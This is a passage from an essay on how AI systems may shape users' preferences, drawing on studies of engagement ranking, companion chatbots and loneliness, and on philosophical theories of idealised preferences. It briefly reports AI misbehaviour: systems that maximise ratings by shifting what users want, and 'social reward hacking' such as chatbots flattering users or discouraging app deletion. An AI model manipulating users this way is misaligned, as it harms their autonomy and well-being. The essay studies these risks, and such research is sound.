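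So the algorithm did serve its users in some ways. Twitter's own experiments had found that it kept people on the site longer. But the extra time came with almost no improvement in what people said they wanted, and with worse political content. The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally, and it measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between political camps.

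### Chatbots and loneliness

A feed mostly competes with other ways of passing the time. A companion chatbot, which plays the part of a friend, partner or confidant, can also compete with other people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user for almost 28. People who used it more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10, compared with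 0.03 for loneliness.

These results come from a randomised trial, but they are still correlations, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might talk to ChatGPT more and also end the month lonelier. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable, but every group used the chatbot, so the season could have caused both changes. The random assignment does show that design affects use. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text, but they are unlikely to have valued ChatGPT 40% more because of the voice.

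Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who named companionship as their main reason for using the service reported lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This negative association was stronger among those who used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Two people who use the service equally heavily could therefore report different levels of well-being, depending on why they use it.

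People's stated reasons were not a reliable guide either. Only 12% chose companionship as their main use, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among the 237 people who shared their chat histories, 93% had at least one conversation involving companionship.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, who led the research, as saying that in many cases people feel more lonely when they engage with AI. The survey can't establish that, because people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they would probably have had lower well-being even without one.

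Studies that follow people over time can show what came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries that found signs that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that chatbot companionship leads to more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also followed users over time and links sustained use to lower well-being through less contact with other people. These studies are better evidence than a single survey, but a divorce or a move to a new city could still produce the same sequence.

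There is also evidence that AI companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports a less favourable result. People in the experiment texted either a randomly chosen person or a highly supportive chatbot every day, and texting the person reduced loneliness over time more than texting the chatbot did.

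These findings can both be true. A conversation with a chatbot can make someone less lonely that evening, while a year of such conversations leaves him with fewer friends. The evidence for short-term relief looks fairly solid so far. The evidence for long-term harm is weaker, because nobody has randomly assigned people to years of heavy companion use, and the harm probably depends on what the chatbot replaces. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researcher Talayeh Aledavood says that the effects depend heavily on context. A company that looks only at engagement cannot see that context, because a man whose chatbot is helping him through a divorce may open the app as often as one whose chatbot keeps him from calling his friends.

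### Conversations that take over the user's judgement

The conversations themselves give a better idea of what heavy use involves. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, hand moral judgements to the assistant, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to a partner. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

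Severe cases were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, though at a hundred million conversations a day that would be 76,000 daily. The risks were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

In one group of these conversations, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, accepted it with little or no change, and came back for the next instruction. These conversations would score high on measures of engagement.

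The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When a transcript showed signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were still above average where users had taken on false beliefs, but well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers found many of these cases by looking for expressions of regret.

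Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more restrained assistant. People who want to be told what to do may be easier to please. They may also have good reasons to defer, as patients do with doctors, and the researchers say that deference is not harmful in itself.

Raw ratings also don't necessarily carry over into a trained assistant. The team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick among them. The chosen reply was disempowering about as often no matter how many replies it was picked from. The reward model therefore neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

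### Asking people what they value

Someone who thinks AI should serve people's preferences can still reject engagement as a measure of those preferences. If what users prefer on reflection is what counts, developers could ask them directly, through surveys or ratings given later.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement data, since surveys produce far too little data to replace it. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay and compare that with how long they did. If a user wanted 10 items and took 13, p is about 3/4, which session length alone could not show. A platform could also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably good but hard to stop consuming. But platforms should not simply try to minimize regretted time. A person who never opens the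 app regrets no time on it, and in the example where tempting items were also better, the best session for the user included one item she would rather have skipped.

Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on what people say they want. It showed each person the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own selection, and readers felt happier. But it became less partisan almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side almost unchanged.

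Whether that counts as a repair depends on the designer's aim. A preference-centred designer can be satisfied, since people got more of what they asked for, but a development-centred one might worry that people will understand their opponents less well. Milli and colleagues found a partial solution: when a reader had rated two tweets equally, they chose the less hostile one. The resulting feeds contained much less hostility towards opponents, did not show people more of their own side, and matched readers' stated preferences just as well. The method may not work as well on a larger scale, because each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked.

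A yes or no given right after reading a tweet is still a stated preference, and people might answer differently after more thought. The screen-time limits in the Allcott experiment come closer to a reflective preference, because people set them in advance, before they were tempted to keep scrolling. An assistant could similarly let a user decide on Sunday how much help she wants with her essays that week. This respects her choice and may help her grow, although someone who is only partly aware of her self-control problems may set the limit too high.

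Ratings collected some time after a conversation would probably identify messages people wished they hadn't sent. They would be less useful when the conversation has changed what the user believes. Most of the people who came away from Claude with false beliefs continued to express those beliefs and did not express regret.

The lonely user has a different problem. Even if he is thinking clearly, he may be unable to say whether six months with a companion chatbot were good for him, because he has not lived those six months without it. Experiments can supply that comparison. In the study Petrova describes, no participant could have known that a stranger would have helped more than the chatbot, but the researchers could tell by comparing the groups. A developer could run similar trials and train assistants on the results. This would still serve something most users say they want, since few people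 want to be lonely. But the developer would have to choose to measure loneliness, and some users would rather have an entertaining evening.

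## When the system changes what people want

Surveys, delayed ratings and trials are ways to measure what people want more carefully, but they assume that those wants are fixed. An assistant that someone talks to every day can change what she wants. A preference-centred developer then has to choose between the wants she had before she started using it and the ones she has now. A development-centred developer can't avoid the problem by aiming for the person she could become, because the assistant also influences who that is. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes the same point about markets, arguing that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create.

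Experiments have begun to detect such changes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. After five minutes of texting, only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above human support. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. The researchers also found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. The data for this finding appear to come from the four-week ChatGPT trial that Fang and colleagues reported earlier.

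Some of this may be ordinary learning. A man who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it tolerable has corrected a mistake, and his values may not have changed.

### A model in which preferences move

Machine-learning researchers usually describe a decision problem with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores what happens. The system looks for a policy, a way of choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add one element, θ, which stands for the person's cognitive state. It includes anything that affects her judgement of events, such as her tastes, beliefs or mood. An action now changes two things at once:

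(next state, next θ) ~ T(state, θ, action)

Here T gives the probability of each result. The reward becomes R_θ, so the same event can score differently depending on who is judging it. In this model, an assistant influences someone if her θ develops differently than it would have if the assistant had done nothing.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He rates a round −100 if the system shows him one and 10 if it doesn't. A single exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates each further round with a conspiracy theory 100. Three rounds of conspiracy theories therefore total 100, while three rounds without them total 30. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him. The original Bob would object to this, but once converted, he would object to anything else, so no policy is best for Bob both before and after.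 They call such a problem normatively ambiguous.

### A year of evenings

Suppose an assistant plans a nurse's free evenings. She now values easy evenings at 5 and study at 3, and would value a compulsive video feed at 2. After a month on a course, she would value easy evenings at 4 and study at 8. After a month on the feed, she would value the feed at 9 and study at 2. She gives one rating a month, and the assistant compares three plans for a year: leave her alone, keep her on the course, or keep her on the feed.

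Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Applied to the nurse, they give these results.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Plan for the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers in each month, as she is that month | Feed (101, against 91 for the course and 60 for leaving her alone) |
| Final reward | Hers at the end of the year | Feed (108, against 96 and 60) |
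| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Leave her alone (60, against 36 for the course and 24 for the feed) |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the assistant | Leave her alone, if she would have stayed the same |
| Constrained real-time | Hers in each month, but the plan must not change her | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking only one month ahead | Leave her alone (5, against 3 and 2) |
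| Privileged | Those of one self whom the designer picks | Depends on the self |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become, none of whom may rate the plan below leaving her alone | Leave her alone |

Under two of the objectives the system puts her on the feed, and under the other five it leaves her alone. To get the course without also allowing the feed, a designer has to decide beforehand that the studious nurse's ratings are the ones that count. The designer could instead choose an idealised, better-informed nurse, but someone would still have to say what that nurse wants.

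The more cautious objectives can also fail. If the nurse were already hooked when the assistant arrived, a system using her initial ratings would keep her on the feed, even if she later began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose great ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry, although he would hate the life once he had it. The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid this, but in most of the paper's examples the constrained objective permits only inaction. ParetoUD, which the researchers designed themselves, allows influence that every self would welcome, but there may be none when the selves disagree sharply.

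They conclude that all eight objectives either risk influence people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be much use. Existing products come close to some of these objectives. A recommender rewarded for each click resembles the real-time version. Training on human ratings resembles the final version, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Waiting longer for ratings looked like a good remedy for praise of a weak draft, but here it would favour the feed.

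Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With real-time ratings, a system that looks one month ahead leaves the nurse alone, while one that looks three months ahead or more chooses the feed. The monthly averages approach 8 for the course and 9 for the feed, so her low rating in the first month soon stops mattering. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if a lasting change of preferences raises the average rating in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause that change. But a very short-sighted system has other bad incentives, such as serving clickbait, which may please people at once but lose their trust later.

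The researchers then give another example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she rates a nudge from her AI personal trainer −100. Once she has exercised, she rates such nudges 100. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical. We therefore can't tell from ratings alone which kind of case the nurse is in. Her later approval, whether it is 8 or 9, could result from either growth or capture.

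Letting Bob rate conversion at −10,000 to show how terrible he finds it would not necessarily correct the sums, because the converted Bob could raise his ratings too. Adding the ratings also assumes that the nurse's 5 today and 9 next year are on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

The examples are simplified and assume that the designer knows how people will change, so they show how each objective can fail but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about practice, because people often help friends and pupils through changes of heart without a theory of whose preferences count.

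### Choosing for a later self

Philosophers have mostly treated the nurse's problem as a choice she makes about her own life. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach someone what she couldn't have known beforehand and also change what she cares about. Her best-known example is having a child. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't work out how much she will value the result, because she has never had the experience and it will change what she values. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

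The nurse could take the course out of curiosity about who she would become. She could in principle try the feed for the same reason, so curiosity doesn't distinguish the two. But it matters that she would be making the choice, and people rarely choose to find out who they would be after a year of compulsive scrolling. An assistant that followed Paul's view would tell the nurse that the course may change what she enjoys and let her decide. It couldn't enrol her based on its own forecast, because the value of finding out depends on her wanting to know.

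Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), thinks that ordinary decision theory can cope if it treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group. She scores each option by a weighted average of what those selves value. If the nurse gives her later self a weight of w and her present self the rest, then

leaving things alone = 5

course = 3(1 − w) + 8w = 3 + 5w

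feed = 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

The course wins only when w, the weight on the future, is between 0.4 and 0.5. Below that range she should stay as she is, and above it she should take up the feed. If she rated the feed at 4 today instead of 2, it would beat the course at every weight. She could give the hooked self less weight than the studious one, but she would need a reason from outside the averaging. Weighting later selves by how closely they resemble her would count against any deep change, including a good education.

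Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work at acquiring a value they don't yet fully have. A student may take a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in symphonies than she can hear. She knows her present reasons are thin and expects to understand the real ones later. If the nurse is like this student, she rates study a 3 but hopes to come to value it more. Her ratings don't capture what she is trying to do, and an assistant that treats the 3 as her settled preference misunderstands her.

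Callard's view separates the two plans better than Paul's or Pettigrew's does, because the nurse may well aspire to care about astronomy, while hardly anyone aspires to a compulsion. But some good changes don't begin with aspiration, as when someone discovers a love of music after a friend drags them to a concert. Aspiring to a change also isn't enough to make it good, since a recruit can aspire to become a devoted cult member. An assistant that talks to the nurse every night could also plant the aspiration before it offers the course.

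### Preferences that shrink to fit

Philosophers who study adaptive preferences are suspicious of contentment, including the contentment people have before an AI system influences them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's tastes change without his choosing or noticing it, which Elster contrasts with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have.

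What happens to the nurse on the feed partly fits this description. After months of broken concentration she finds studying hard and concludes that it was never very interesting, so her rating for it falls from 3 to 2. Her 9 for the feed fits less well, because her phone offers her endless options and she hasn't had to adjust to a lack of them. Addiction is probably a better comparison.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum write mainly about people who have adjusted to poverty or unequal treatment. Sen argues that people in lasting hardship often learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so measures of satisfaction understate what they lack. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Indian villages who had no reliable clean water but did not seem to feel that anything was wrong until a government programme reached them. Instead of satisfaction,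 both philosophers look at what people are able to do and be.

If the nurse left school at sixteen because her family needed her wages, her rating of 3 for study may be an adaptive preference. This is a problem for the cautious objectives in the table, which treat who she is without the assistant as a neutral starting point. Judging outcomes by what she can do favours the course, since it leaves her with more options and the feed leaves her with fewer. But that standard is separate from her own ratings, so anyone who uses it must defend it.

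An assistant can also be too quick to dismiss adaptive preferences. Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of them helps show which ones are. A runner with ruined knees who comes to love swimming has adapted to her limits, but no assistant should try to talk her out of swimming.

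### Marks of a legitimate change

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 18% of their respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence them, partly because they wanted to make their own decisions. But even an assistant that doesn't argue has to choose what to mention first and what to leave out. *Constructive Alignment* therefore concludes that developers should govern influence, since they can't eliminate it. To do that, they need a way to tell acceptable changes in what people want from unacceptable ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that this requires knowing how a change came about. If someone's moral judgements have matured, a system should follow the later ones, but if they only fluctuate, it should smooth out the variation.

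Whether people understand how their wants are being changed is useful but imperfect evidence of whether the change is good. If the nurse would want the feed less once she knew how its designers had built it, that is a good reason to distrust the change. But people can know that a feed is compulsive and keep scrolling, as those who set limits on their own phones seem to do. And a good teacher may change a pupil's tastes over a year without either of them noticing.

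Another mark is whether she changed her mind for reasons. The nurse learns during the course what the subject contains, which gives her grounds to value it more, while the feed works largely by repetition. Similarly, *Who's in Charge?* counts it as a distortion of a user's values when she adopts confident moral verdicts without critical engagement. But some good changes don't come from reasons, since people don't argue their way into loving the sea or another person. An assistant can also mislead with good reasons by presenting only those on one side.

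Reversibility is a poor test for changes like education. The nurse can't unlearn how to read a star chart, and she wouldn't be better off if she could. A better test is whether she could still leave, by dropping the course or putting the phone down for a week, without much distress.

Endorsement both before and after the change is the most demanding standard, and it gives the best result here. The assistant should ask the nurse today whether she would like to become someone who cares a great deal about study, which is a different question from how she wants to spend tonight. She may say yes to that and no to becoming someone who lives for the feed. If she says yes to study and is still glad after the course, she has endorsed the change both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues' model can't directly record such an answer, because its reward functions score events and can't score a change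 from one reward function to another. They list this among the model's limitations.

Even so, the test excludes some good changes. A teenager may resent every piano lesson and be grateful for them at thirty. It also allows some bad changes, such as those a willing cult recruit goes through. And a system could get round the test by changing people in small steps. If the nurse's liking for the feed rises by half a point at a time, she might approve each step and never be asked about the full rise from 2 to 9. People therefore have to be asked about where the changes are likely to end, and someone has to forecast that honestly.

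*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, turns several of these ideas into limits on what a system may do while it tries to make someone's life go better:

- It should not build up conflict between her immediate wants and her longer-term goals, identity and values.
- She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast compared with a baseline.
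- Factual errors behind her preferences should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The feed could easily pass the second limit, because the paper has the person judge from her final state, and by then the nurse is hooked and content. Whether it passes the third depends on where the designer sets the cap. The course raises her rating of study by 5 points and the feed raises her rating of itself by 7, so a cap of 6 would allow the course and block the feed. But the same cap would also block a better course that raised her rating of study from 3 to 10. The size and speed of a change may be useful warning signs, but they don't show whether the change is good.

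The choice of baseline matters even more. Compared with no intervention, the course changes the nurse a lot. Kanwal and Tran suggest in their paper that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor, and by that standard the course would hardly count as influence. They acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where someone's existing path already involves addiction or discrimination, and they leave the measures and tolerances for others to choose. A designer who applies their limits still has to make value judgements, but must state them openly.

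### The relationship in which preferences form

All these marks apply to one change at a time. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should look at the whole relationship between a person and an AI system. Socioaffective alignment means making the system serve the person's goals while taking account of how person and system shape each other socially and emotionally. The relationship changes both what she wants and how she judges what she gets, which makes alignment a "non-stationary target".

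Companions and long-term assistants may be a special case because people are more willing to take advice from someone they feel close to. The same sentence may have more effect coming from a companion of six months than from a search engine. This effect depends on the user perceiving a relationship, so it can occur even if the system has no feelings. Memory and personalisation strengthen that perception by making the system seem hard to replace.

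One risk is "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape users' preferences so that it earns short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, at the expense of their long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a companion app might flatter users or, as Replika's chatbots have done, discourage them from deleting the app.

Kirk and colleagues then set out three dilemmas that arise within one person. Should the system cater to her present wishes or challenge them for her later benefit? How can she keep making her own choices while the system shapes her preferences? And how should she balance an AI companion against other people? They connect these dilemmas with psychological needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. They favour systems that use evidence and sound argument to help people become more of who they want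 to be, if the user has asked for that help. They don't say how to weigh the needs against one another, so the essay helps developers recognise these dilemmas more than resolve them.

A later trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, suggests a more practical test. It randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first they found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. At no point did they find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful than the colder ones.

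Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. People became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. The researchers describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern psychologists also see in addiction.

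The result is less alarming than that comparison suggests. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and sadness about a goodbye is not a disorder. Novelty also fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. The researchers reply that people in a good relationship come to feel better understood, whereas participants felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

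The nurse's single rating of 9 may therefore combine two answers. An assistant could ask how much she enjoyed last night on the feed and, separately, how strongly she wants to go back tonight. If she comes to want it more while enjoying it less, she has a reason for suspicion that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of astronomy. If she continues to both want and enjoy it, her answers give no such reason, and the disagreement about whether she has lost anything remains.

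## Asking what a wiser version of the person would want

If the nurse both wants her feed and enjoys it, anyone who thinks she has lost something needs a standard other than her present ratings. One candidate is her ideal preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers call this correction idealisation. It is the main attempt to reconcile serving what people want now with serving what they could become, because it relies on the person's own wants but allows them to differ from what she asks for tonight.

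### Two ways to correct a want

In 1874, the philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's future good as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the results of every course of action open to them. Later philosophers similarly start with what someone actually wants, add information, correct mistakes in reasoning, and treat whatever the person would then want as good for them.

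Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), describes a process that a real person could at least begin. In what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, someone repeatedly brings the relevant facts vividly to mind, without anyone praising or blaming them for the result. A desire that survives this process is rational. Suppose the student with the weak draft dreads writing because a teacher once mocked her in front of the class. Whenever she faces a blank page, she reminds herself that her current teacher is a different person and that most first drafts are bad. If the dread fades, it was irrational in Brandt's sense, but if no amount of such reflection would change it, it counts as rational even though it began with a humiliation.

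Brandt limits the facts to those available at the time. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the person complete knowledge of their own body, mind, history and circumstances, along with unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. This turns an ordinary person, A, into an idealised one, A+. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. His idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

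Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because becoming A+ changes what a person needs. For example, A+ has no wish to learn because he already knows everything, but learning may still be good for A.

This matters when the student asks to have her essay written. Her idealised self can already see every flaw in the draft and doesn't need practice. But if she were about to become the student again, with the student's abilities and deadline, she might well want her student self to want some coaching. She would know whether the student will become a journalist, how much one evening of revision would teach her, and whether she is too tired to learn from it. She would also consider how unpleasant the student will find the work, just as Lonnie-Plus considers how little Lonnie will enjoy the fluids. She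 might advise the student to spend twenty minutes fixing the argument and then go to bed.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity. It considered a future AI far more capable than people, which might do great damage by carrying out their wishes literally. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry of the same name illustrates the proposal with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and picks box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

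In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

- They knew more, so that their wishes no longer rested on false beliefs.
- They thought faster, so that they could follow arguments they would otherwise abandon.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. A jealous man who would like to be less jealous gets his wish before the AI consults him.
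- They had "grown up farther together", so that the prediction includes what they would learn from living with and talking to one another.

The AI would then act on wishes that converge across people and fit together. Yudkowsky also wanted it to keep track of how unpredictable each extrapolation was, how far it contradicted itself, and how hard its result would be to explain to the person today. Stopping the AI from doing something would take less agreement than getting it to steer everyone towards a particular future. He meant the procedure as a starting point, and its result could include replacing the procedure with something better.

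The convergence condition is the main addition to Railton's account, in which the adviser advises only one person. On a smaller scale, a developer might use the condition to choose an assistant's defaults. If nearly all students would, on reflection, want to hear that a draft is weak, the assistant could tell them without asking each one first. But if their idealised selves would disagree about ghostwritten essays, the developer would have no common wish to act on.

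Nobody knows how much people's wishes would converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how a mathematical simulation will end. Enough knowledge could turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, but it isn't obvious that the hunter-gatherer's own wishes would then have guided anything. Growing up together could also produce agreement through conformity. Ten friends who talk for a year may all come to want something because the most confident of them wanted it first.

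### Can one adviser know every life?

An adviser has to know what two lives are like to compare them fairly. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable, because some experiences can be known only by having them, and having one can make another impossible. For example, someone who has kissed many people can't find out what kissing someone new would be like for a person who has never kissed anybody.

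An adviser might get round this by living one life, forgetting it, living the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 set out Sobel's objections to this in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Suddenly remembering a quiet life in a monastery, along with a thousand other lives, may be nothing like having lived it. The process might also drive the adviser mad. And an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see the ordinary person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

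Connie Rosati raised a related problem in a 1995 article that Norlin (1995) reviewed. Someone who chooses between a life of attending closely to other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts the adviser's authority. If understanding my friends' hurt feelings requires an empathy that I lack, I may not care what my empathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self loves it.

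Norlin points out that these arguments only work against full information. If the adviser knows only what the person is capable of knowing, she remains recognisably the same person, and Rosati might accept the result. This seems right for the student's evening, since she can learn that her draft repeats itself without living a thousand lives. It helps less with whether to become a writer at all, because she may not be able to find out enough beforehand to decide.

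Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate several versions of the person, developed from different moments and along different paths, and these versions would vote and make trades. Suppose the student's parliament has three journalists and seven members who never wrote again after school. A simple vote would favour having the essay written. But the journalists care much more about this choice, so they might win coaching on the essay by giving way on something the other seven value. With a parliament, nobody has to remember every life or go through the amnesia.

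Someone must still choose the parliament's members, and that choice can change the outcome. A parliament of seven journalists, for example, would have no need for a trade. Muehlhauser and crazy88 acknowledge this problem, and also that detailed simulations might be beings we owe something to. A commenter on their post asked why a parliament should be acceptable within one person when nobody accepts it as a full solution to disagreements between people. The most likely answer is that the parliament's result is only evidence about what is good for her, which can be useful without being decisive.

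Yudkowsky, replying to the same post, questioned whether living a life always puts someone in the best position to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an adviser to count that as a reason to give him some. He would rather the adviser judged possible experiences by his current values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he may acquire later. This avoids the heroin problem, but it relies more on the values of the present self, who may know nothing about the good things they could discover.

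### Why correct preferences at all?

David Enoch's objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005) applies even if a perfect adviser is possible. We charge a watch's battery because there is a correct time and a failing watch may show the wrong one. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Likewise, if a person's wants determine what is good for her, there seems to be no reason to correct them. A theorist who corrects them seems to believe in a right answer that doesn't depend on what the person wants.

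Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends idealisation against Enoch, although he had attacked full-information theories fifteen years earlier. He compares idealisation to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester has people cleanse their palates, makes sure they are equally hungry for each flavour, and varies the order, all without any view about which flavour people ought to prefer. The procedure helps people notice what each flavour is like, and their own liking determines which is best for them.

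In the same way, a woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. Sobel argues that someone who bases a person's good on their desires has every reason to prefer desires for things as they really are. He concedes that his reply doesn't resolve other difficulties, including the one about first kisses. Enoch was unconvinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

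Sobel's argument seems strong, but it supports some corrections better than others. It justifies showing the student what a term of writing practice would be like, but it doesn't obviously justify making her more patient or less afraid of deadlines before asking what she wants, because these changes would affect how she responds to the facts without giving her any new ones. Yudkowsky's third condition, under which people become more like the people they wish they were, therefore needs a separate defence, and the natural one is that they wish to be that way.

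A developer can also avoid Enoch's dilemma by using idealisation as evidence. Muehlhauser and crazy88 stress that Yudkowsky wanted a method by which an AI could estimate what is valuable well enough to act, not a definition of what is valuable. Improving the method then makes sense for the same reason as charging the watch. But the developer must say what the method should estimate. It could be what the student will endorse in five years, or how well her life will go by some other measure, and these may differ.

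### Different corrections give different answers

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes cases in which it seems plainly right to correct what a person wants, whether by adding feeling or taking it away. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but he would donate the money if he vividly imagined the lives it could save. Ernesto is trapped under a boulder and can't bring himself to cut off his hand, though on calm reflection he would want himself to do it and live.

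Both kinds of correction are available for the student, and they needn't agree:

| What changes before she decides | What she might then want |
|---|---|
| She learns how much practice improves people's writing | Coaching |
| She vividly imagines failing the course | The essay, tonight |
| She considers the matter calmly, without the deadline in mind | Coaching, or an extension |
| She talks it over for a week with friends who let AI write their essays | The essay |
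| She talks it over for a week with working journalists | Coaching |

None of these is a trick, and each leaves the student knowing or understanding something she didn't before. But a designer who picks one of them has largely determined the result. Using her own standards to choose the correction is appealing but circular, since her view of which corrections are best may also change as she reflects.

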